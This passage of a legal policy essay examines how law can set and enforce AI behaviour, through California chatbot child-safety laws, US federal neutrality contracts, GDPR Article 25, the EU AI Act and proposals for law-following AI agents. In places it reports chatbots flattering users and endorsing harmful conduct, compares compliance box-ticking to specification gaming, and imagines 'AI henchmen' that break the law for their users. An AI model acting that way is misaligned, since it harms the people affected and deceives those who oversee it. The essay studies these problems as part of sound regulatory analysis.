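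The new wording still requires judgement, but an auditor can apply it to a transcript without investigating why the company trained the chatbot to flatter. For example, the auditor could submit 200 school essays that teachers have already graded and count how often the chatbot calls a failing essay brilliant. The auditor could also compare the chatbot's answers with human ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did.

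Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Large operators must also pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor can see the necessary documents, including records of how the operator tested its safeguards, but the law does not expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot. The state's attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause.

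In the same week, Newsom also signed laws that require California to create a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue for damages.

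An operator must determine each user's age or treat every user as a child, so it can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing who its users are. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that many other states' laws apply only if the operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor.

The timetable appears to leave a six-month gap in protection for minors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, including the three-hour reminders, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. Until then, only the rules that protect users of all ages, such as the suicide protocol, will clearly apply.

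Like California, several other states now regulate these products. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that the laws share several themes: disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and forbidding chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. A bill that passed in New York in 2026 builds on the language of California's AB 1064.

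### Neutrality as a term of federal contracts

The US government has set much broader values for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets out two principles, which the White House budget office (OMB) repeats in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

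The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma.

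Truth-seeking is partly testable. An agency can ask a model 1,000 factual questions with known answers and 200 to which the honest answer is that nobody knows. To test neutrality, it could request matching essays for and against a higher minimum wage and compare their length, quality and number of caveats. But equal treatment is the wrong goal when the evidence favours one side, and people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about whether a lopsided answer is biased or accurate.

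The order avoids much of this difficulty by prohibiting developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A slant that came from a model's training data would not clearly break that rule. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing the judgements that guide a model, for example in its system prompt or specification.

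The budget office's guidance therefore relies mainly on documents. At a minimum, a vendor must submit its acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and its limitations, and guidance for users. It must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can request more if needed, such as information about training, system prompts and bias test results. Vendors do not normally have to hand over the model's weights. Unlike China's standard, the guidance does not set a number of test questions or a pass mark.

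Each agency enforces the principles through its own contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and must also try to modify existing contracts, as GovExec (2025) reported. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its purchasing rules through an acquisition letter.

A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) therefore advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully. It is unclear whether any agency has ended a contract or penalised a vendor over a biased model. The guidance and the Energy Department's letter show that the government has made neutrality a contractual term, but proving a breach is much harder than writing the term into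 a contract.

### Vagueness and compelled speech

The US Constitution limits how far a legislature can impose such values on everyone. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily, and courts are stricter when the law restricts speech. A one-hour limit on conversations would easily pass this test, but an undefined duty to be "aligned with human values" probably would not. The flattery rule in Adam's Law falls somewhere in between.

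The First Amendment also restricts laws that compel speech. Courts generally accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, so California can probably require chatbots to tell users that they are AI. A law requiring every chatbot to endorse a contested moral view would be much harder to defend.

The US government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it can choose what it buys. But it can't use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution. The government could therefore require the model it buys to be neutral, but it would have difficulty requiring a vendor to make all its models neutral.

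California's Age-Appropriate Design Code shows that even a duty to assess risks can raise a free-speech problem. The 2022 law applied to online services that children are likely to use. It required these services to write reports on how their products might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued.

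In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment. In its view, the state was forcing companies to give opinions about harmful content and using those companies to censor it indirectly. The court sent the rest of the law back for closer analysis. In March 2025 the trial judge blocked the entire law again, and California appealed.

Adam's Law also requires risk assessments and a public child safety policy, so operators could bring a similar challenge. California could reply that a chatbot operator assesses its own product's behaviour, whereas a social network or video site must assess what other people post. That difference helps California only if courts do not treat the chatbot's answers as the operator's own protected speech.

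### Is a chatbot's answer speech or conduct?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that states can regulate AI output more freely than human speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects the editorial choices that social media companies make through algorithms. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a human, makes the choices. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a Florida judge also declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but it settled without a final ruling.

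The committee also cites Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who note that AI output may carry a person's own ideas if that person carefully shaped it. If a developer writes a detailed specification and trains a model to follow it closely, the model's answers look more like the developer's own expression. A law that makes developers align their models could therefore strengthen the developers' free-speech defence.

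The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that AI has no First Amendment rights, but that restricting its output might violate people's rights. An adult user who wants a partisan or flattering chatbot could argue that the state may not take it away.

The main counter-argument is that design rules regulate conduct. A time limit applies equally to a chat about algebra and one about politics, and turning off notifications does not change the chatbot's answers. This is a good defence of the default settings in Adam's Law, but it is weaker for the 14 behaviours, because an official has to read what the chatbot wrote to decide whether it flattered a child or claimed to be conscious.

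For those rules, the committee argues instead that the bill mostly covers statements an adult would probably be liable for making to a child. This is convincing for sexual content and encouragement of suicide, but adults can legally flatter children. If a court struck down the flattery rule, the rest of the law could survive, because its provisions are severable.

### The federal campaign against state laws

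State rules also face opposition from the White House. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. The order's theory is that a company deceives its customers if a state makes it replace a true answer with a false one.

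The order cites Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. But many AI outputs are decisions or recommendations, which are not simply true or false. In the earlier hiring example, a state law requiring equal invitation rates would change whom the tool selected without making it say anything false about an applicant. The federal argument would be stronger if the state made the tool report false qualifications.

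An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to agree with it or Congress to pass a statute. The order's proposal for federal legislation would leave state child-safety laws in place. The argument that California is forcing chatbots to change truthful answers would also be weak against most of Adam's Law, since a chatbot that tells a thirteen-year-old it is in love with her is not giving a truthful answer.

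### What makes a rule on behaviour workable

| Rule | Required behaviour | What the company must achieve | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 1e | Put human life first and do not weigh people by personal characteristics | A design that follows the rule | Federal Motor Transport Authority, before approval |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Drive safely and legally | At least the safety of careful and competent drivers | The government, before and after authorisation |
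| California, AB 1064 (vetoed) | Avoid a list of harms to children | A chatbot not foreseeably capable of them | Never in force |
| California, SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Avoid 14 behaviours and keep to fixed default settings | Reasonable measures against the behaviours, and the exact settings | Independent auditors, prosecutors and courts |
| US federal contracts | Be truthful and ideologically neutral | Compliance with the contract, shown mainly through documents | The agency buying the model |

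A rule can state a value precisely and still be hard to enforce. Germany's ban on weighing people against each other is clearer than Britain's standard for safe driving, but a British regulator will be able to learn far more from a fleet's crash records than a German regulator can from accidents in which a car had to choose between two people. The German rule works best as a ban on a design feature that an inspector can look for.

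The California bills show that support for a law depends heavily on what it requires companies to achieve. Lawmakers kept most of AB 1064's list and added to it, but the new law passed with OpenAI's support once it required companies to take reasonable measures rather than make a chatbot incapable of foreseeable harm. Even CalChamber's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), which opposed an earlier version unless it was amended, called the bill an important step in the right direction.

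"Reasonable measures" leaves an auditor or a jury to decide how many failures are too many.

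## Legal duties on the design process

Lawmakers can use a management-based rule, as American food safety law does for meat processors, instead of writing a detailed list of values or setting a pass mark. Such a rule prescribes the steps a developer must follow but lets the developer decide how much weight to give each value and what result is good enough. The European Union has applied this method to software design since 2018.

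### Data protection by design

Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must "implement appropriate technical and organisational measures" that are "designed to implement data-protection principles", both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing. The article's example of a measure is replacing names with codes, and its example of a principle is collecting no more data than necessary. The controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing and the risks to people.

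Article 25 also covers default settings. Unless the user changes them, the controller may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose and may not make a person's data accessible to an indefinite number of people.

The case for regulating design, instead of just compensating victims, is older than the GDPR. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) describes a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a woman with HIV. She suspected that people at a Finnish hospital had read her records without permission but could not prove it, because the hospital had no full log of who had opened them. Finnish law already offered compensation for unlawful disclosure. The court held that this was not enough and that the state owed her "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access. An access log is one way to turn a value, in this case privacy,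 into a feature that an engineer can build.

Bygrave doubted that Article 25 would produce many such features. He argued that its language is so vague and complex that it is effectively unreadable to engineers without legal training. He also expected regulators to have trouble imposing stiff penalties for breaching such a general duty.

He also objects that Article 25 binds controllers, while other companies often make the basic design decisions. The GDPR says only that producers of software "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. For example, an employer that buys an AI hiring tool may be the controller but be unable to redesign the tool, while the company that could redesign it may have no duty under Article 25.

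The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, responded to the charge of vagueness with its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The guidelines confirm that Article 25 does not require any specific measure, but the controller must choose measures that work and be able to show that they do. It can use indicators of its own choice, such as an error rate or a fall in complaints, or explain why it considers its measures effective. Cost can affect which measures it chooses but does not excuse having none.

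Although the guidelines don't specify what an engineer should build, an inspector can ask a controller for its indicators, results and written reasoning. A controller that has none of these is in breach, regardless of what the ideal design would have been.

### The fines and how much regulators have collected

Regulators have imposed larger penalties under Article 25 than Bygrave's argument would suggest. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, fined Meta €265 million for infringing Article 25 alone, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” inquiry*. Someone had exploited a Facebook tool for importing contacts, and the data of about 530 million users ended up online. *Public by design*, a note by the law firm Shoosmiths, called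 Article 25 an unusual basis for a fine.

A later case against Meta shows how a design can fail even when each part seems harmless. Facebook's "View As" feature let users see their own page as another person would see it. In July 2017 the company added a video uploader. Anyone who used both with a birthday-greeting feature received a digital key to that other person's whole profile. In September 2018 attackers wrote scripts to collect these keys and could then log on to about 29 million accounts. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million, including €130 million for the system's design and €110 million for its defaults. The rest was for poor reporting and records.

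The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) fined TikTok €345 million after examining, among other things, settings that made children's accounts public by default. IAPP's *Ireland's DPC issues 345M euro TikTok children's privacy fine* lists several other infringed provisions besides Article 25, so Article 25 can account for only part of the fine.

Italy's data protection authority has also applied Article 25 to an AI chatbot. It fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for violating six articles of the GDPR, including Article 25, as datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports. Courts can annul such decisions. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the authority's separate order against OpenAI for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the alleged infringements, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection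 Authority’s order* (2026).

Collecting the money is slow. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, updated in April 2026, lists these three Irish fines as under appeal, and a company does not have to pay until a court confirms the fine. The commission has collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the more than €4 billion it has imposed in fines of all kinds, and none of the €505 million that rests entirely on Article 25.

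Both Meta cases also followed a data leak. Article 25 was meant to make companies consider privacy before they built anything, but in these cases it served mainly to assign blame afterwards. Default settings, like those in Adam's Law, are easier to police early.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act extends this approach from privacy to all fundamental rights, such as equal treatment and free expression. Article 9 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

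Suppose a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating. Under Article 9 it would have to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as losing track of darker faces more often and wrongly reporting that those students left the room
- remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by training on more varied faces or by dropping face tracking
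- control the risks it cannot remove, for example by having a person review every flag
- give schools the information they need about the remaining risks and, where appropriate, train their staff
- test the software before release, against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance

The company repeats this process throughout the life of the product, using what it learns after sale, and documents it.

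The Act sets no maximum for wrongful flags. The company chooses the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as frontier developers do under the Code of Practice. But the order of the steps is legally binding. If the company knew about the problem with darker faces, had a feasible fix and only put a warning in the manual, it broke the rule. An inspector can establish that from the company's files without needing a numerical limit.

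*From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026) points to duties to use relevant and representative training data, keep technical documentation and record the system's operation. Some organisations, such as public authorities, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

### Late standards and self-assessment

Article 9 does not specify how a company should estimate a risk to something like human dignity. The Act leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Kaminski (2026) therefore calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards, and sees this as a threat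 to the Act's substance and legitimacy.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the two standards bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depend on the standards. The duties for uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 9 therefore has no enforcement record.

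When the duties apply, companies will check much of their own compliance. In seven of the Act's eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, credit and policing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In the eighth, biometrics, an outside body must carry it out unless the provider has applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products, which often involve an outside assessor.

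After a provider assesses its own system, authorities can still demand the documentation and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it has breached its duties. But in most areas no official has to look at the design before the system goes on sale.

### Can product safety law protect fundamental rights?

Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines two legal traditions with different structures, product safety and fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores the differences. This is difficult partly because technology changes faster than rules do. A law that treats AI as a product also draws attention to product defects and away from how institutions use AI. Institutions tend to keep working the way they always have, and the bodies that Europe built to certify machines and toys have little experience with discrimination or free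 speech.

A laboratory can measure how much lead comes off a toy's paint, and one limit can apply to every toy of that kind. By contrast, IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out that a right takes shape afterwards, through arguments about particular cases. If the exam software flags a student who looks away from the screen because of a disability, a court may have to consider whether the school knew, what alternatives it had and how it treated the student's explanation, and no threshold set beforehand can cover all of that.

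*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, objects to delegating the job of managing these risks to standards bodies, which he considers unsuited to dealing with fundamental rights.

These objections are stronger for some rights than for others. Discrimination has accepted measures, though they compete, and a provider can compare error rates between groups before selling a system. Dignity and freedom of expression have no such measures, so a standard can do little more than require the provider to consider them and document its reasoning. Almada and Petit want officials to address the combination's problems as they implement the Act and in future legislation, and do not call for abandoning it.

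### Ethics by design and legal protection by design

Moraes defends legal duties on design by comparing them with the voluntary alternative, "ethics by design", which means building ethical principles such as fairness and transparency into a system. "Legal protection by design", an idea from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, means building systems so that people can exercise their legal rights against them.

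His example is a hypothetical system that helps officials decide who receives social benefits. He modelled it on a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority's algorithm treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits, tens of thousands of families suffered severe financial hardship, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Under ethics by design, the authority might check its data for bias, train its caseworkers and set up a review board. These steps could do a lot of good, but if the board decided that speed mattered more than explaining decisions, a rejected applicant would have no formal way to challenge that choice. Under legal protection by design, the system keeps logs and lets a human overrule it. The applicant can demand an explanation and complain to a regulator or go to court, where the logs serve as evidence.

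Moraes says ethics lacks three things that law has: enforcement, a procedure for balancing conflicting values, and "closure", meaning an authority that can end a dispute. He also rejects turning legal rules into code that applies automatically, because nobody could contest the result.

His example of legal protection by design, the cookie banner, also shows that approach's weakness. The banner is meant to let people refuse tracking, but many companies design theirs to wear users down until they accept. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, compares this kind of compliance to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but misses the purpose. A company could treat Article 9 the same way, by producing a thick risk file for a design it had already chosen.

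Engineers who build a benefits system also need some method for choosing between speed and explanation, because they have to make that choice years before a judge reviews and settles it.

### IEEE 7000 as a worked procedure

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, offers such a method. It is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A team describes the system and its setting, asks the people it affects what they value, and ranks those values. The team then turns the values into requirements and traces each requirement into the design. To draw out values that people might not mention, the team asks them about the system's benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties they feel bound by.

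The following example is invented. A housing association with 20,000 homes wants an AI system to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency.

| Step | What the invented team does |
|---|---|
| Describe the setting | It finds that tenants write in many languages, and that some requests concern heating or mould in homes with babies |
| Gather values | Tenants stress health and fair treatment, repair workers want manageable days, and managers want to control costs |
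| Rank them | Health comes first, then fair treatment, then working conditions, then cost |
| Write requirements | For fairness, a tenant's fluency must not affect priority. In a paired test, at most 2% of requests may change rank when only the quality of the writing changes |
| Trace them into the design | Each requirement gets a number, which the team attaches to the relevant component and test |

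The team takes 500 old requests and writes a fluent and a clumsy version of each. In 55 pairs, or 11%, the two versions get different priorities, with the fluent one usually ranked higher. The team then splits the system in two. One component extracts the facts, such as the type of fault, the indoor temperature and the age of the residents, and the other ranks the request using only those facts. In a test with 500 new pairs, the priorities differ in 8, or 1.6%.

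An inspector could start from the second component, find the requirement it serves, and trace that requirement back to the tenants who asked for fair treatment. If the association later removed the component to save money, the record would show which value it had given up.

The inspector could not say whether the ranking was right. Another landlord could follow the same procedure, document every step just as carefully, and put cost above health. Anti-discrimination law rules out some rankings but leaves many open.

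The procedure also suits a narrow system much better than a general-purpose model. The housing association knows who its tenants are and what the system is for. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no single setting to describe, and an engineer cannot trace "be honest" to one component of a neural network. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the model's specification and the post-training that teaches the model to follow it.

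### Using the model specification in law

A law can require developers to publish their specifications, follow them and describe them truthfully, without dictating their content. California has treated privacy policies this way since 2004. A website that collects personal data must post a policy, and its operator breaks the law by failing to follow it, knowingly or through material negligence. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement over misleading privacy claims. Officials could enforce these rules without first agreeing on how much privacy people should have.

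The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to include a specification in the report they send to the AI Office. The specification must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. Signatories must also provide the system prompt, which can quickly change a model's behaviour. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts.

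The Code does not require developers to publish the whole specification. They must publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but does not require a specification.

In 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in *Time* that leading developers disclose the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Ball is a policy analyst sceptical of heavy AI regulation, and Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who fears that humans will lose control of AI. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would go further and have citizens help write the models' principles, a process he calls "public constitutional AI".

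Publishing a specification helps only if the developer uses the published text. In late 2025 a user extracted much of a long document about Claude Opus 4.5's character and values from the model. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on such a document, which it had not yet published, and released a new constitution in January 2026. Outsiders normally can't tell whether the published text differs from the one used, so enforcing a duty to be truthful about a specification requires an inspector with access to training records.

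Models also fall short of their specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, so a company could not easily attribute the result to a rival's bias. Newer models may do better, but a law that treated every departure as a violation would still put every developer in breach as soon as it took effect. A more workable duty would require the developer to train its model to follow the specification, measure how often the model departs from it, publish the figure and correct serious departures.

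Sometimes the specification does not make clear how a model should respond. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 requests on which the models diverged sharply. When AI judges assessed whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, they often disagreed, partly because they read the same passage differently. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach in such cases.

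A legal duty to follow the specification could make this ambiguity worse. A developer that promises its AI will never flatter users is easier to sue than one that promises it will be "helpful and balanced", so developers' lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. Lawmakers could respond by listing subjects that every specification must cover, as the Code does.

In the United States, such a list could conflict with the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A law that let developers describe their principles in their own words would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would let them be vague.

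## Existing law as the standard an AI system must meet

If the law requires a company to publish and follow a model specification, the company still chooses the values. A legislature could instead draw them from existing law. The statute would forbid an AI system to do anything that would be illegal for a person in its place, rather than require it to be "aligned with human values".

### Whose values a statute can adopt

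The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers can decide how AI should behave without first discovering the true moral principles. People disagree too deeply to settle what those are, so he thought developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could all accept on reflection. He considered several ways of finding them: looking for principles that different traditions already share, such as basic human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; and combining people's actual views by voting.

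Democratic legislation already combines people's views by voting, though imperfectly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. An American bill must pass two chambers with different electorates, and courts can strike down the resulting law if it violates the Constitution. People who disagree about whether a law is good usually agree on where to find it, and courts provide the "closure" that Moraes finds missing in ethics.

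The values that companies choose lack this backing. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Google had been trying to make its images more varied. Many people concluded that AI products reflected the liberal views of the companies' employees, while critics on the left had long complained of other biases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Jack Boeglin says that alignment now mostly reflects the personal views of workers at leading AI companies.

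Averaging everyone's preferences would not necessarily keep an AI system within the law. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, a model trained on local approval would learn to help with bribes. They would make lawfulness, accuracy and honesty fixed limits and let models reflect different values within them.

The argument from legitimacy depends on how a country makes its laws. China's requirement that chatbots uphold the Core Socialist Values is also existing law, but no freely elected legislature passed it. Even in democracies, laws can lag behind society, favour dominant groups and conflict with the laws of other countries, as Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

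### Three ways to use law

Kolt and colleagues use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems around law, and they divide it into three pathways. Law can supply the rules, a method for interpreting them, and a structure for the relationship between an AI system and the people it serves.

Suppose a company that sells magnesium tablets has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, run its marketing. The agent writes advertisements and buys space for them on websites it chooses. A manager tells it to say that the tablets are "clinically proven to cure insomnia", although nobody has run a trial.

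If existing law is the standard, the agent refuses to make the claim, because a human marketer who made it would break the law on deceptive advertising. It refuses whether or not that law applies to software. It can still write a persuasive advertisement. Kazeev and Phan draw a similar line, allowing a model to draft a sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. California's SB 53 already judges a model's conduct by comparing it with a human's, since the catastrophic risks it covers include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

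Legal interpretation helps when the rule is unclear. The manager might next suggest the slogan "Sleep like a baby". Courts distinguish vague boasts, which no sensible buyer relies on, from specific factual claims, and an agent could reason from those decisions. It could interpret its developer's rules in the same way. If its system prompt includes "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account, it would consider similar cases and the purpose of the instruction. This might reduce how often AI judges disagree about what the same passage of OpenAI's specification means.

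Kolt and colleagues look for structure in agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees. It limits what agents may do without permission, sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, and controls what they may delegate. If the manager has approved $5,000 of advertising and a website offers a $20,000 package, the AI agent should ask before buying it. A duty of loyalty would also stop it from choosing a worse website because that site pays the agent's developer a commission.

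Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, says that scholars have treated law as an umpire, which calls a foul when an AI system misbehaves, and neglected its use as a coach. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027, the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best available room costs $1,000. Booking it is legal, and so is booking a cheaper room in the next city, so an umpire would not call a foul in either case. But the law on authority bears on whether ChatGPT may spend that much, and the law on interpreting agreements suggests looking at the user's past bookings and at normal commercial practice. The duty of loyalty rules out choosing a hotel because it pays OpenAI more. Criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user would not mind.

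Coaching may well produce better agents, but it would be difficult to enforce, because it is much harder to show that a developer taught its model too little contract law than to show that an advertisement was false. The first pathway, in which law supplies rules that an agent can be caught breaking, is therefore the most useful for a statute.

Developers already use law to some extent. OpenAI's specification requires its models to comply with applicable law. Anthropic based parts of its original constitution for Claude on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

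### What a regulator would have to decide

A requirement to "obey the law" is more definite than one to "be aligned with human values", but a regulator could not yet test whether an AI system meets it. Kolt and colleagues list five decisions that someone has to make first.

| Decision | Main options | In the advertising example |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The place where the system or its servers operate, or where the developer, user or affected people are | The seller is in Texas and the buyers are in Germany |
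| Body of law | Private law, such as contract and tort, or public law, such as criminal law | Advertising law alone, or also copyright in the photographs and the privacy of the people targeted |
| Interpretive method | Mainly the words of the law, or mainly its purpose | Whether a claim can be true and still break the rule |
| Level of assurance | A maximum failure rate, or a formal guarantee | How many unlawful advertisements in 100,000 are too many |
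| Enforcement | Technical controls or legal sanctions | A filter on health claims, or a fine |

Whether an AI agent's action is legal can depend on which jurisdiction's law applies. American law generally lets a seller say that a supplement supports sleep if there is good evidence, whereas EU law generally allows only health claims that the EU has authorised. An agent could follow the strictest law everywhere, but that would impose one country's restrictions on all the others. A national legislature can avoid part of the problem by regulating only what agents do to people in its own territory.

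The required level of assurance has to be realistic. A maximum failure rate allows some unlawful advertisements, but a formal guarantee is possible only for requirements much narrower than obeying the law. For example, ordinary software can ensure that every published advertisement containing the words "clinically proven" has a study attached, but not that the study supports the claim.

O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring AI systems to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and they leave the exact list to further research. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars, does not try to record a consensus. Nobody proposes that AI systems obey every law.

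### Legal duties for AI agents

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Making agents better at doing what users want would not solve this, because some users want them to commit crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve their users but refuse to act illegally.

A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's early sketch of the idea on an internet forum, objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. That is true only if the person whose preferences it follows wants to obey the law.

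More unusually, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties on the agents themselves. An agent would become a "legal actor", with duties it could breach but not necessarily any rights. They reject the objection that software is only a tool. They accept that we blame the attacker for a stabbing and not the knife, but argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

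Software has no money to pay a fine and nobody can send it to prison, so its duty needs a human or a company behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues give examples of what a legislature could enact:

- Anyone developing an AI agent must take reasonable care to make it law-following.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with some exceptions.
- Anyone who deploys such an agent is strictly liable, which means liable even without being careless.
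- Anyone who knowingly uses such an agent is liable.

Hernandez Delgado suggests giving an AI agent assets it could lose, held in a fund that would pay for the harm it caused. Spanish law recognises comparable entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and the communities that own blocks of flats. They hold their own assets, and people can sue them. British authorised unit trusts are similar, and the financial regulator must approve them before they operate. These precedents show that the arrangement is legally possible, but it could backfire. If a victim could claim only from the agent's fund, a company might put in $1 million and let the agent take risks worth far more.

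O'Keefe and colleagues would start with AI agents in government. Legal immunities often protect states and officials from lawsuits, so the threat of paying damages is a weak deterrent. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with AI henchmen that obeyed such orders would lose that protection. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before it took on a sensitive government role. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that an agent should follow the law even when instructed not to.

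Government use is a sensible place to start, because the government is the customer and can require AI agents to follow the law in its contracts, as the US government has done with ideological neutrality. It is also much easier to establish whether an agent opened a citizen's tax file without authority than whether its answers were neutral. But a government that wanted agents to break the law for it would have no reason to test whether they obey it, so the legislature would have to impose the test and someone independent would have to run it.

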